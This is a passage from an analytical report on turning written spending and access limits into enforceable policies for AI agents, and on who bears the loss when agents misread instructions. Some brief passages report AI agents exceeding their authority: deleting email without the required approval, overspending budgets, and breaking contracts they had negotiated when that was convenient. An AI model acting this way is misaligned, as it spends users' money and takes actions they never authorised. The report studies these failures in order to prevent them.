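The policies are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. Cedar has two kinds of rule, "permit" and "forbid". It allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, so it blocks anything that nobody has permitted. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes most of the path from a sentence to a decision:

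1. **The rule in words.** An administrator writes which tools an agent may use and under what conditions. One example, from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500.
2. **The generated policy.** A language model translates the sentence into Cedar. In the example, the limit becomes `context.input.amount < 500`, which refers to the amount in the agent's request.
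3. **Automatic checks.** The service builds a schema, a list of the available tools and their inputs, and rejects any policy that mentions something else. A program called Cedar Analysis then looks for logical mistakes, such as conditions that can never hold. The model uses the errors to correct its policy.
4. **Human approval.** Someone reviews the drafts and turns the chosen one into a real policy. The service deletes unused drafts after seven days, according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*.
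5. **Enforcement.** A gateway between the agent and its tools compares every tool call with the policies and refuses whatever they don't allow.

The gateway enforces Cedar rules without using a language model, so text hidden on a web page can mislead the agent but can't change the limit.

Some written rules can't be turned into policies. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer version of the service that sets these rules aside before it starts translating. "Always act in the customer's best financial interest" can't be translated because it names no action to allow or block. A ban on weekend wire transfers can't be translated because the policy language has no way to work out the day of the week. Setting such rules aside is safer than guessing, because a guessed policy could pass every check and still enforce something other than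 the written rule.

### One refund rule and two valid policies

Suppose a shop's rule is "Managers may approve refunds up to $500", and its refund tool takes a customer ID and an amount in whole dollars. A direct translation into Cedar limits each refund:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__approve_refund",
  resource
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
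  principal.getTag("role") == "manager" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

In Cedar, the "principal" is whoever makes the request, here the person using the agent. Their role comes from their login, which the model can't alter, while the amount comes from the agent's tool call.

The shop may instead have meant that one customer can receive at most $500. Cedar can't express this, because it considers only the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains how Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar, can also count or add up earlier actions in the same session, meaning a series of requests with a shared ID. A per-customer policy keeps the permit rule above and adds this one:

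```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__approve_refund",
  resource
) when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__approve_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.customerId: context.input.customerId,
          input.amount: x
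        } && tp(t)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 500
};
```

This rule adds up the refund requests for the same customer over the past 24 hours, including the current one, and blocks the current one if the total is above $500. It follows the pattern of the spending cap in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. Both policies are well formed and mention only inputs that the tool has, so both should pass a syntax check. They differ on the second refund:

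| Refunds to one customer in one session | Per-refund policy | Per-customer policy |
|---|---|---|
| $300 for a broken lamp | allowed | allowed |
| $300 for a broken chair, an hour later | allowed | blocked, because the total would be $600 |

The sentence fits the per-refund policy slightly better, but a shop worried about fraud could easily have meant the other policy, and it could also have meant $500 a day for each manager. AWS advises authors to state what a total or count applies to.

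The per-customer policy also has problems. Suppose the manager now offers $150 for the chair. The customer would receive $450 altogether, but the gateway may still block the refund. AWS's guide to writing Dogwood rules in English says that such totals include refused attempts, which would bring this customer's total to $750. But AWS's technical documentation says the same records cover each "authorized request", which seems to exclude refused attempts.

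The limit is also easy to escape, because the caller supplies the session ID and each new session starts from zero. The same customer could receive another $500 a minute later. AWS warns that limits of this kind aren't a security control against a determined caller. Enforcing a limit per customer requires a ledger outside the session, much like the one the two merchants needed for their shared budget.

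Even the choice between "permit" and "forbid" can change the result. A translator could read the sentence as a cap and write a rule forbidding managers to approve refunds above $500. If another rule lets all senior staff approve any refund, a senior manager can approve a $900 refund under the permit version but not under the forbid version.

### What automated reasoning can prove

Cedar Analysis converts each policy into a logical formula. A solver, a program that works out whether a formula can be true, then covers every possible request, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample. AWS gives an example of each main kind of finding:

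| Finding | Policy | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The rule can never apply | The customer's tier must be both Gold and Platinum | The author meant "or", and the rule allows nothing |
| The rule always allows | An order must contain at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | Every order passes |
| Two rules conflict | One permits refunds under $100 to Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 to them | The permit rule has no effect |
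| A new version allows more | A ban on discounts for limited-edition goods now applies only above 200 items | An order for 73 items used to fail and now passes |

The last example is easy to get wrong by eye, since the edit adds a condition and so looks stricter.

The solver can also prove that two Cedar policies are equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same requests. If they aren't, it can usually produce a request that one allows and the other denies. For `amount < 500` and `amount <= 500`, that request is a refund of exactly $500.

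But the solver can't determine which version the shop wanted, because each formula describes only a policy, not the shop's intention. Even software that could read the original sentence perfectly couldn't settle the matter if the sentence leaves it open. The proofs provide verification, but a person still has to do the validation by checking that the policy is the one the shop wanted. AWS accepts this in its guide to Dogwood rules, which leaves the final judgement to the owner of the written document.

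*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that later checks can't find. A musician shares an album through an app and writes that band members may download any track. If the schema stores each user's role as text, the rule becomes "the user's role is band member", and members of every other band can download the album too. The policy doesn't contradict itself, and it neither allows nor blocks everyone. A better schema would record which band made the album and who is in that band, but a check that uses the faulty schema can't distinguish that band's members from those of other bands.

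### How often models write the right policy

In 2023, Cosler and colleagues published nl2spec, a tool that involves users in translating ordinary sentences into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order and time. More recent studies have measured how often language models write correct access policies.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested how well models turn written requirements into access policies in the Cedar language. The 375 requirements came from 44 domains, such as invoice approval, and each came with formal checks. A "floor" check detects over-restriction by listing requests that the policy must allow, and a "ceiling" check detects over-permission by setting the most that the policy may allow. In a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements but passed every check for 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time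 and passed every check for 30.7%.

In one of the paper's examples, a company lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, unless the manager is using the company's own network. A reasonable-looking translation has one rule that allows payments on approved invoices during business hours and another that allows payments requested from the company network. The second rule was meant to waive only the approval requirement, but it also leaves out the limit on hours, so a manager at the office can issue a payment at midnight.

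Most of the models' policies were partly right, since they passed about 70% of the individual checks. Some failures may be due to faults in the checks, which AutoCedar generated with the help of a language model.

AutoCedar first has a model write each requirement as small pieces of Cedar, which a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves one at a time. It calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved pieces, then has the model revise its policy until it satisfies them all. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 requirements, each with a reference policy that a separate program had compiled. GPT-6-Luna matched the reference in 132 cases when it wrote the policy directly and in 178 when it worked within AutoCedar.

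AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed formal verification against their checks. But 19 of them, about one in ten, differed from the reference because the checks were wrong. In at least 16 of the 19, the checks required the policy to allow something that the reference forbids. More proofs against the same checks wouldn't have found these errors.

Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements in that test were clearer than most real documents. They also derived 316 access requests from existing documents about healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's policies decided 268 of them correctly, compared with 109 for policies that the same model wrote directly. Many of the directly written policies' errors came from schemas whose categories were too broad to make the necessary distinctions.

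Accuracy looks much better for single sentences. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) presents NGAC-IR, which translates rules into a format from the US standards institute NIST. A language model fills in a fixed template for each sentence, recording who may or may not do what and under which condition, and ordinary software builds the policy from the templates. The researchers compared the results with 714 sentences from four public datasets, without knowing which system had produced each result. NGAC-IR's rules matched the meaning of 95.7% of the sentences.

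| Test | Model or system | What counted as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 requirements | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | passed every check | 30.7% |
| 375 requirements | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | passed every check | 33.6% |
| 200 requirements | GPT-6-Luna alone | allowed the same requests as the reference | 66.0% |
| 200 requirements | GPT-6-Luna within AutoCedar | allowed the same requests as the reference | 89.0% |
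| 714 sentences | NGAC-IR with open models | rules matched the sentence | 95.7% |

The figures in the table aren't directly comparable, because a whole requirement has many more places for an error than a single sentence does. If every sentence had a 95.7% chance of being right, independently of the others, a document of 16 sentences would be entirely right only about half the time. Testing one sentence at a time also can't show whether an exception in one rule cancels a restriction in another.

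The 95.7% also doesn't cover what happens when NGAC-IR exports its rules. The language of NIST's enforcement software can't express conditions, so the export turns them into comments, which the software ignores. For example, a policy might contain the rules "students can register" and "students cannot register after registration closes". Without its condition, the ban would always apply, and because bans override permissions, no student could ever register. The specification loss would happen during the export, after the model had understood both sentences.

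A company that keeps the same tools may do much better than these averages. Zhou and colleagues invented an organisation with one document system and six possible actions, such as reading and sharing. They trained a small model on general access rules, then on 1,024 of the organisation's cases. The second round of training raised its success on new combinations of rules from 7.8% to 94.9%. However, someone has to supply the correct policies for the training cases, and a real organisation's written rules are unlikely to be as regular as the invented ones.

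### Translating the policy back into words

Back-translation turns a finished rule back into an ordinary sentence and compares it with the original sentence. NGAC-IR does this with a separate call to a language model, along with a few simple checks. It sent 10.5% of the 714 sentences (about 75) to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 it had translated wrongly. If a reviewer corrected all 26, five errors would remain.

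By comparison, an earlier system's tests of policy structure caught only 9.2% of the errors researchers had planted. One such error gave a user access to a patient's whole record when the written rule allowed access only to the medical identifier. The two figures come from different sets of errors, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a policy's structure is a poor guide to its meaning.

Back-translation works less well when the original sentence is ambiguous. The shop's per-refund policy would be translated back as "A manager may approve a refund of $500 or less", which looks like a perfect match. The translation of the per-customer policy would include a 24-hour total that the shop never mentioned, so the check would probably flag it. If the shop wanted a limit per customer, the check would pass the wrong policy and flag the better one. A person who reads the longer translation might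 realise that the original sentence could mean either limit.

### Several versions and the cases that separate them

Another remedy is to generate several policies and compare them. AWS's service already returns alternatives, which *ListPolicyGenerationAssets* describes as different options or variations based on the original text. With Cedar, the comparison can be exact. If two versions are equivalent, the reviewer needs to read only one, and if they aren't, the difference shows what the original text left unclear.

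However, agreement between versions is weak evidence that they are right. In training experiments, Zhou and colleagues had two small models each write eight policies per requirement. All eight were wrong for 35% of the requirements with one model and 32% with the other, so neither choosing the best policy nor taking a vote could have helped in those cases. Versions are probably more useful if the developer asks for different readings, such as a limit per refund, a limit per customer and a limit per manager.

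The comparison can also produce a question for the author. In a small study that Lahiri reports, questions of this kind from TiCoder made developers much better at judging code. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with people who write access policies. The closest evidence comes from Vatsa and colleagues, who asked 14 people which of two policy excerpts handled a particular request better. They chose AutoCedar's excerpt in 82 of 98 answers. This suggests that people can compare policies when they have a concrete case, but the study measured preferences and didn't use the answers to correct anything.

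Concrete cases help models repair a policy. When Zhou and colleagues told a small trained model which checks its policy had failed and gave examples of wrongly decided requests, its success rate rose from 42.9% to 64.0% after one revision. Telling it only that the policy was wrong raised the rate to 45.3%. The examples came from checks that already contained the right answer, which the author would have to supply in practice.

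On present evidence, back-translation is the best way to find rules that don't match their sentences, and reviewing requirements in small pieces before writing the policy gives the best results for whole policies. There is less direct evidence for test cases, but they are the only one of these methods that suits an unclear sentence, because the author doesn't have to notice the ambiguity or read any code.

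Two questions would settle most of what the refund rule leaves unclear: "May a manager approve a refund of exactly $500?" and "A customer received $300 this morning. May the manager approve another $300 this afternoon?" The shop should keep the answers with the policy. If someone later edits the rule, software can run both cases again and report any answer that has changed.

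## An order for 500 tons of sugar: who bears the loss from an ambiguous instruction

If nobody asks such questions in advance, someone has to pay for a wrong guess. For well over a century, courts have been deciding who pays in disputes between people, and the leading English case is about a cargo of sugar.

### Five hundred tons, more or less

In the 1860s Livingston, a merchant in Liverpool, ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius. His letter set a maximum price and allowed 50 tons more or less if that helped the agents find a suitable ship. The agents bought about 400 tons and sent it in one ship, and Livingston refused to take it.

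Livingston took the order to mean a single cargo of 450 to 550 tons, so he considered 400 too little. The agents understood 500 tons as the total, which they could ship in parts. A budget is ambiguous in much the same way if it could apply to each purchase or to all of them together.

The agents sued and lost on appeal, but the House of Lords reversed that decision in *Ireland v. Livingston* in April 1872. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent honestly acts on one, the principal can't reject what the agent did on the grounds of having meant the other. The agents therefore didn't have to prove that their reading was the better one.

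This rule puts the loss from a reasonable misreading on the person who chose the words. That made sense for a letter to Mauritius, because the buyer could easily have written "in one ship", while a question from the agents would have taken weeks to reach Liverpool.

It also mattered that the agents weren't ordinary sellers. A seller who promises 500 tons and delivers 400 has broken the contract. In the sugar case, Justice Blackburn described a different kind of supplier, who "merely accepts an order" and promises only to try to fill it (quoted in *Vaitalingham v. Holland Colombo Trading Society*, a later cement case from Ceylon). An assistant that a shop runs to sell its own goods is closer to a seller, so the case for giving it the agents' protection is weaker.

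Other courts adopted the rule. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) quoted an American version of it in a case where the instructions were scattered through an exchange of letters, as a user's may be scattered through a long chat. Under the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a jury could also infer that principals had accepted a provisional contract if they learned of it and didn't object within a reasonable time. A user who keeps an unwanted shirt for two months may likewise be taken to have accepted it.

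*Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York case from 1893, suggests a limit to this rule. The plaintiff claimed $2,655 because a contract to hire a ship didn't specify the right ports and rates for the cargo. The court noted that the defendants would not have been liable if the disputed phrase had come from the plaintiff's own letters of instruction. The rule protects an agent who has to interpret someone else's unclear words, but an AI agent that drafts the mandate itself may have written some of those words.

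### When an agent should ask

A century after the sugar case, agents could much more easily ask what an instruction meant. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the English Court of Appeal said that an agent relying on one reading of an ambiguous instruction must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the ambiguity is obvious from the instructions and there is time to ask, the agent may have to ask before acting.

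The Arizona Court of Appeals (1970) had already applied a similar duty to a title company handling payments from a sale. The seller had told the company to send the payments to his wife in place of child support, which is normally monthly. The contract let the buyers pay early, and they paid everything at once. The court held that the company had a duty to call the seller, because his instructions didn't make clear what he wanted done with a lump sum.

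Each provision in that case looked harmless until the lump sum arrived. Likewise, "$500 for a desk and a chair" may seem clear until the agent finds that each costs $300. A duty to ask therefore has to continue throughout the task.

An AI agent can usually send a question in seconds, so failing to ask is harder to excuse than it was for the agents in Mauritius. In the experiments on budget phrases and other unclear limits, however, AI agents seldom asked. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, which leaves a record that courts rarely have for human agents. If that text lists two readings of a budget and the agent then buys without asking, the user has good evidence that the ambiguity was apparent.

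### Actual authority

American law reaches similar results through "actual authority", the power a principal has actually given an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of US agency law. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent has authority to do what the principal stated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

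An agent's understanding of an instruction is reasonable if it matches what the agent knows the principal meant. If the agent doesn't know, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context, bearing in mind the agent's duty to the principal.

For a human agent, the test would probably work out like this:

| Instruction | What the agent does | Actual authority? |
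|---|---|---|
| "Around 300 yuan" | pays 330 yuan | probably, unless the agent knows that 300 is a firm limit |
| "$500 in all" | buys a $300 desk, then a $300 chair | not for the chair |
| "Find me a shirt, but do not buy it" | buys the shirt | no |
| "Book a good hotel in New York" | books a room at twice the price the user expected | depends on context, such as earlier bookings |

Authority also covers the terms of a purchase. In an Open Casebook example, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign an ordinary purchase agreement, but not one that sends Paul's unrelated claims over school bullying to arbitration. The example draws on a 2018 case in which a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. Shopping agents may face this problem often, since online shops commonly ask customers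 to accept long terms before they pay.

A principal may have to pay for a purchase even if the agent lacked actual authority to make it. If the principal's own words or conduct led a shop to reasonably believe that the agent could buy, the agent has "apparent authority" and the purchase binds the principal. The principal can claim the loss from the agent, because the agent has a duty to follow lawful instructions. Apparent authority can also continue after actual authority ends, much as the old access token still worked in the shirt example.

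A human agent must have authority to appoint a subagent, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If this rule applied to the children's party, the company behind the main agent couldn't avoid a claim by showing that another company's cake agent had overspent.

### Software isn't a legal person

Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship between two persons, and a company can count as a person. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. So an "AI agent" isn't an agent in this legal sense, and it has no money to pay a claim.

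One response is to treat the software as the user's tool, so that the purchase is the user's own act. It may then not matter whether the program interpreted the instruction reasonably. This is simple for shops, but the user loses the protection that a principal has against a careless human agent.

Another response is to treat the company that provides the software as the agent, since a company can owe duties and pay damages. But under the Restatement, a company is an agent only if it agrees to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control, and its terms of service may deny that it has agreed. If a court still treated the company as an agent, the sugar rule would protect it when its software acted on a reasonable reading of the instruction, and the user would have a claim when the reading was unreasonable.

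That seems the better fit, but it needs one adjustment because a provider's software may interpret the same phrase for thousands of customers, while the agents in Mauritius interpreted one letter. Section 2.02 takes into account the circumstances the agent has notice of. After enough customers have complained that "$200 for the four of us" became $200 each, the provider should no longer be able to defend that reading as an honest mistake.

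But the rule on ambiguous orders covers only some translation errors. When two merchants each approved $60 against a $100 budget, the instruction was clear and nobody misread it. The user would have to claim that someone failed to enforce the limit.

### Electronic agents and card payments

US law already covers simpler "electronic agents." The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Its official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts contracts that electronic agents help to form, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

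The model law lets people undo some mistakes. Someone who accidentally orders 100 lamps instead of 10 from a shop's automated system can cancel if the system offered no chance to correct the error. The customer must notify the shop promptly, return the lamps or follow the shop's instructions, and not have benefited from the lamps. But this rule covers errors a person makes when using someone else's program. It doesn't clearly help a user whose own assistant misreads the request but makes no error in filling in the shop's form.

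Card rules have a similar gap. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use counts as unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. For debit cards and bank transfers, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. These definitions concern other people, so it's unclear how they apply to software, but a user who connected a card to an agent has a weak claim that its purchases were unauthorized. The right to dispute goods that don't match the order doesn't help much either, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

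In practice, banks treat these mistakes as the customer's responsibility, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). The claim comes from Aaron Painter, head of the identity-check company Nametag, and the article cites no bank's rules. It names American Express as the only card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. Painter advises giving the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance, which caps the loss regardless of who is legally liable.

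AP2 leaves open the question of who bears the loss, as Luitel notes.

### What the AI AGENT Act would change

Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 21 July 2026. The official record lists no other sponsor and shows that the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The bill's prospects are uncertain. A Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Warner by 1 October, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

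The bill would require large online platforms to let users act through AI agents of their choice. It would also impose duties on those agents. In the discussion draft from June, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), an agent would have to:

- avoid acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
- avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user
- use the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person
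- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request
- get the user's specific permission before passing authority to another company's AI system

Users couldn't waive these duties by accepting terms of service. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes similar duties in the bill as introduced.

The phrase "reasonable expectations of the user" could change the result in a case like the sugar order. Under the House of Lords' rule, the agents won because their reading was reasonable. But Livingston could also have reasonably expected one full cargo. If so, an agent could satisfy the old rule and still breach the duty in the draft. The same could happen with "book a good hotel in New York", Davis Wright Tremaine's example of a request that could lead to a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

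Even so, a user wouldn't necessarily get their money back after a breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the draft, and could impose fines and remove providers from a register. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no express right to sue. Another bill in the same package gives that right to survivors of AI-generated sexual abuse images, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The draft also attributes an agent's violations to its provider when they form "a pattern or practice", so a single misread order might not lead to any enforcement.

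The draft also covers only agents that deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so a purchase from a small furniture shop could fall outside it. It counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so someone using OpenClaw on a home computer, as Yue did, could owe the duties to themselves and have no company to complain about.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill doesn't settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers. The June draft would create a working group on harm from agents' actions, including actions due to "genuine mistake", but the group would cover only harm to businesses and the government. Under the draft, state law would still apply unless it conflicts with the act, so most disputes over money would continue to depend on contract and agency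 law.

### Who could have prevented the mistake most cheaply?

Lawmakers who want to divide these losses could start from an idea that Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which is to put a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Suppose agents misread one purchase in 200, and each misreading costs $60. The average loss is 30 cents a purchase. The other figures here are also invented:

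| Who acts | Precaution or remedy | Average cost per purchase | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | approves every order, which takes 50 cents' worth of time | 50 cents | up to 30 cents |
| Provider | has the agent ask about the most doubtful tenth of orders, at 50 cents each | 5 cents | 20 cents, if this catches two thirds of the errors |
| Merchant | takes back mistaken purchases at $8 each | 4 cents | up to 30 cents, if the goods can be resold |
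| Payment network | refunds every mistaken purchase | 30 cents | none, because the network now bears the loss |

The case for making the **user** bear the loss is that users know what they meant and can often clarify it easily, for example by adding "in all" to a budget. They can also limit the balance on the account. But people don't know which of their words will cause trouble, and they usually can't see how the software has turned those words into a rule. In the table, checking every order costs more than the errors do.

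The **provider** controls how the software interprets requests, when it asks questions and what it shows the user before buying. It can also correct a common misreading for all its customers at once. One objection to making the provider pay is that users who regret a purchase could claim they meant something else. Another is that a provider facing large claims might make its agent ask about everything or refuse ordinary purchases. A rule that excuses the provider when the agent's reading was reasonable would reduce both problems.

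A **merchant** can often undo a mistake more cheaply than anyone can prevent it. A shop can put a returned shirt back on the shelf, and it profits from mistaken orders if it can refuse returns. But the merchant never saw the instruction and had good reason to trust the order. Making merchants pay for every misreading could also lead small shops to turn agents away. Some sales can't be undone, since a hotel can't resell last night's room. A right to return unused goods promptly seems fair, perhaps with the provider paying for shipping if the agent's reading was unreasonable.

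**Payment networks** can spread losses over many customers and apply one refund rule to many shops. They can also stop some overspending on a budget shared between merchants. But they are unlikely to catch a misread request, because they don't normally receive the user's conversation with the agent. A refund from the network would pass the cost on to other merchants and cardholders, including those who never use an agent. Charging the network makes more sense when it has approved a payment that breaks a signed limit it was supposed to check.

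When an instruction is ambiguous, the provider should usually pay if its agent chose an unreasonable reading or ignored an obvious reason to ask, and the user should pay if the reading was reasonable. This rule is close to the law for human agents, but it would work only if the user could prove what happened, and the provider normally holds the conversation. If the provider can't produce the original request and the agent's record of what it did, a court could presume that the user's account is correct. Keeping those records costs little, and the provider is the only company in the chain that has them throughout.

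## What the cases share and where they differ

Mistaken purchases that cost similar amounts can have quite different causes, so anyone deciding who pays for one, or how to prevent the next, needs to know what kind of mistake it was.

| Instruction | Constraint | Where the system checked it | What went missing | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$500 in all" for a desk and a chair | each payment at most $500 | payment service | "in all" | asking about two purchases of $300 |
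| "around 300 yuan" | usually a ceiling of 300 | only in the agent's own choices | the room on either side of 300 | a question, when the price passes on one reading and fails on another |
| $100 for purchases at two shops | total at most $100 | each merchant separately | the other merchant's sale | a shared ledger that holds money |
| sell $58 million of shares | 58 million index units | order system | the unit | a hard limit on the order's total value |
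| $100 for a party | a $100 ceiling for each sub-agent | each token separately | subtraction of money already given out | allowances that add up to the budget, or a shared ledger |
| a trip "within $2,800" | separate limits for each planner | each planner separately | how the costs combine | a test of the whole trip's cost on fresh price scenarios |
| find a shirt, but don't buy it | none | nowhere | the whole ban | a check at checkout |
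| suggest deletions, but wait for approval | none | nowhere | the need for approval | an approval check before deletion |
| managers may approve refunds up to $500 | each refund at most $500 | gateway | perhaps a limit per customer | a test case with a second refund |
| 500 tons of sugar, give or take 50 | 500 tons in any number of ships | nowhere, until the dispute reached court | a single cargo, by the buyer's account | "in one ship" in the letter |

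Only the share sale, the inbox and the sugar order are real incidents. The yuan budget and the trip come from tests in which nobody bought anything, and the others are worked examples, so the table can't show how common each failure is. Almost every row involves over-permission, perhaps partly because a refused purchase produces no bill to dispute.

The cases differ most in where the missing information was when the system needed it. Merchant A had a record of its own sale, the agent provider had the ban on buying the shirt, and the correct value of the share order was on the trader's screen. In those cases, software could have moved the information to where it was needed. Only the buyer knew whether the sugar had to come in one ship, but a question could have brought that out. Nobody knew what the Lisbon hotel would charge in May, so the system could only estimate it.

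### Five kinds of loss

To tell the kinds of loss apart, imagine repairing one part of the system and see whether the loss remains.

The $100 budget would hold if every merchant could see every earlier payment, because the rule already limits total spending and only a record of earlier actions was missing. Dakota's mandates have the same fault, since the count restarts from zero when a mandate is replaced.

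Even perfect records wouldn't keep the party within budget, because no check adds the sub-agents' ceilings together. On the trip, the planners have to judge the total before anyone has paid for anything. Both cases need a rule about the total, because each existing check covers only part of it.

In the share sale, the constraint kept the original number but applied it to the wrong quantity. The same error occurred when a limit on a sum became a limit on each payment, and when a limit on the number of changed payments became a limit on their value. Better records don't help here either, but a read-back that states the constraint's consequences can expose the error.

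Even all of these repairs together might not fix the refund rule, "around 300 yuan" or the sugar order. In each case the problem is a possible **wrong reading**, but the constraint is a defensible interpretation of the words. Even a perfect comparison of the words with the rule might reveal no error, so the principal has to decide which reading is correct.

In the shirt and inbox cases, there was no restriction at the enforcement point. Even if the shopping agent's provider had interpreted the ban perfectly, the retailer would still have accepted the order.

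Several of these problems can affect one purchase at once. Suppose an agent writes a $100 budget as 10000, meaning cents, and two payment providers with separate ledgers both read it as dollars. The agent can spend $20,000. Joining the ledgers reduces that to $10,000, and someone who tested only the ledgers might think the problem was fixed.

### Is this a principal-agent problem?

*Agency Theory* describes the classical theory, in which both parties are self-interested, their goals partly conflict, and the agent knows things that the principal doesn't. Most of the cases here can arise without conflicting goals. The party's sub-agents, for instance, gain nothing by overspending.

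*The principal's other problems* (Hendry, 2002) extended the theory to honest, dutiful agents. Such agents can still fail through what Hendry calls honest incompetence, and principals can have trouble specifying their objectives. With one exception, these assumptions led to essentially the same predictions as the standard theory. Hendry therefore suggested that effects usually blamed on self-seeking may come from the agency relationship itself. If that's right, a $600 furniture bill is weak evidence that the assistant had aims of its own.

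The remedies may still differ. Kauppi and van Raaij (2015), in *Opportunism and Honest Incompetence*, studied government employees who ignored centrally negotiated purchasing agreements. Guidance and training reduced this, but monitoring the employees' output didn't. The study also found that the principal may have information that the agent lacks, the opposite of what is usually assumed. This fits the furniture buyer, who knows that $500 is the total. Both honest mistakes and conflicting goals contributed to the employees' behavior.

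The principal's understanding of the agent matters too. In *The Role of Mentalizing for Reward Design and Management in Principal-Agent Relations*, Foss and Stea (2013) argue that agency theory rests on "tenuous cognitive assumptions" and that a principal who is better at working out what the agent thinks can get more from the relationship. A shopper who knows that models tend to treat "around 300 yuan" as a ceiling can instead write "between 250 and 350", which models follow much more reliably.

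The law also addresses agents' honest mistakes. Rasmusen (2004) treats an agent's mistaken contracts as a fundamental problem in their own right, and notes that the loss ordinarily can't fall on the agent, who may be too poor to pay. Software never has money of its own to cover a loss.

AI agents can have conflicting interests. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then broke them when that was convenient. The paper concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives to keep their agreements.

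A translation error can also lead to a conflict. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that an AI agent and its designer share a goal in principle, but the agent pursues the goal as stated. If the stated goal differs from the intended one, the agent can score well on its own measure and leave the designer worse off. The paper calls such systems "weakly strategic". The travel planner behaved this way when it spent money that was left over only according to its cost estimate.

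### Where delegation loses value

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* offers a way to measure such failures without assuming a selfish agent. It defines agency loss as

value of the best authorized action − value of the action the agent chose

and judges both by the principal's mandate, using the best available information, which may be more than the agent had. Suppose the mandate gives a $300 desk and a $150 chair a combined value of 10, and the chair alone a value of 3. If a $250 cap on each payment leads the agent to buy only the chair, the agency loss is 7.

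The $600 furniture purchase has no agency loss in this sense, because the formula covers only actions within the agent's authority. The paper scores anything outside that authority separately as a violation, so a forbidden purchase that turns out well can't count as a gain. Most rows of the table therefore describe violations, while the formula mainly measures over-restriction and poor choices among permitted actions, including doing more than the task required. If two actions are both adequate, the one that uses fewer resources and changes less ranks higher in the paper.

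The paper attributes losses to five sources:

- **Mandate:** the agent translates what the principal authorized into the wrong goals, permissions or priorities. "Around 300 yuan" and the refund rule fit here.
- **Information:** the agent acts on incomplete information, or the principal can't see what the agent is doing. The merchants lacked each other's sales figures.
- **Authority:** permissions change as work passes between agents, tools and companies, as with the shirt.
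- **Coordination:** each action looks acceptable alone but the combination isn't, as with the party and the trip.
- **Adaptation:** the agent's memory or habits change. The inbox arguably belongs here, since compaction rewrote the agent's memory.

Separating mandate from information is useful in practice because the two gaps need different remedies. Missing sales records call for more data, while uncertainty about what the principal meant calls for a better interpreter. The other boundaries are less clear. The two merchants' problem, for example, involves both coordination and information. The paper allows for such overlaps by classifying the sources without adding them up.

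The framework is theoretical and hasn't been tested in experiments. Its delegation rule requires a sub-agent's permissions to stay within those its parent granted, but this doesn't limit total spending, as the party budget shows.

### Contracts that norms and courts complete

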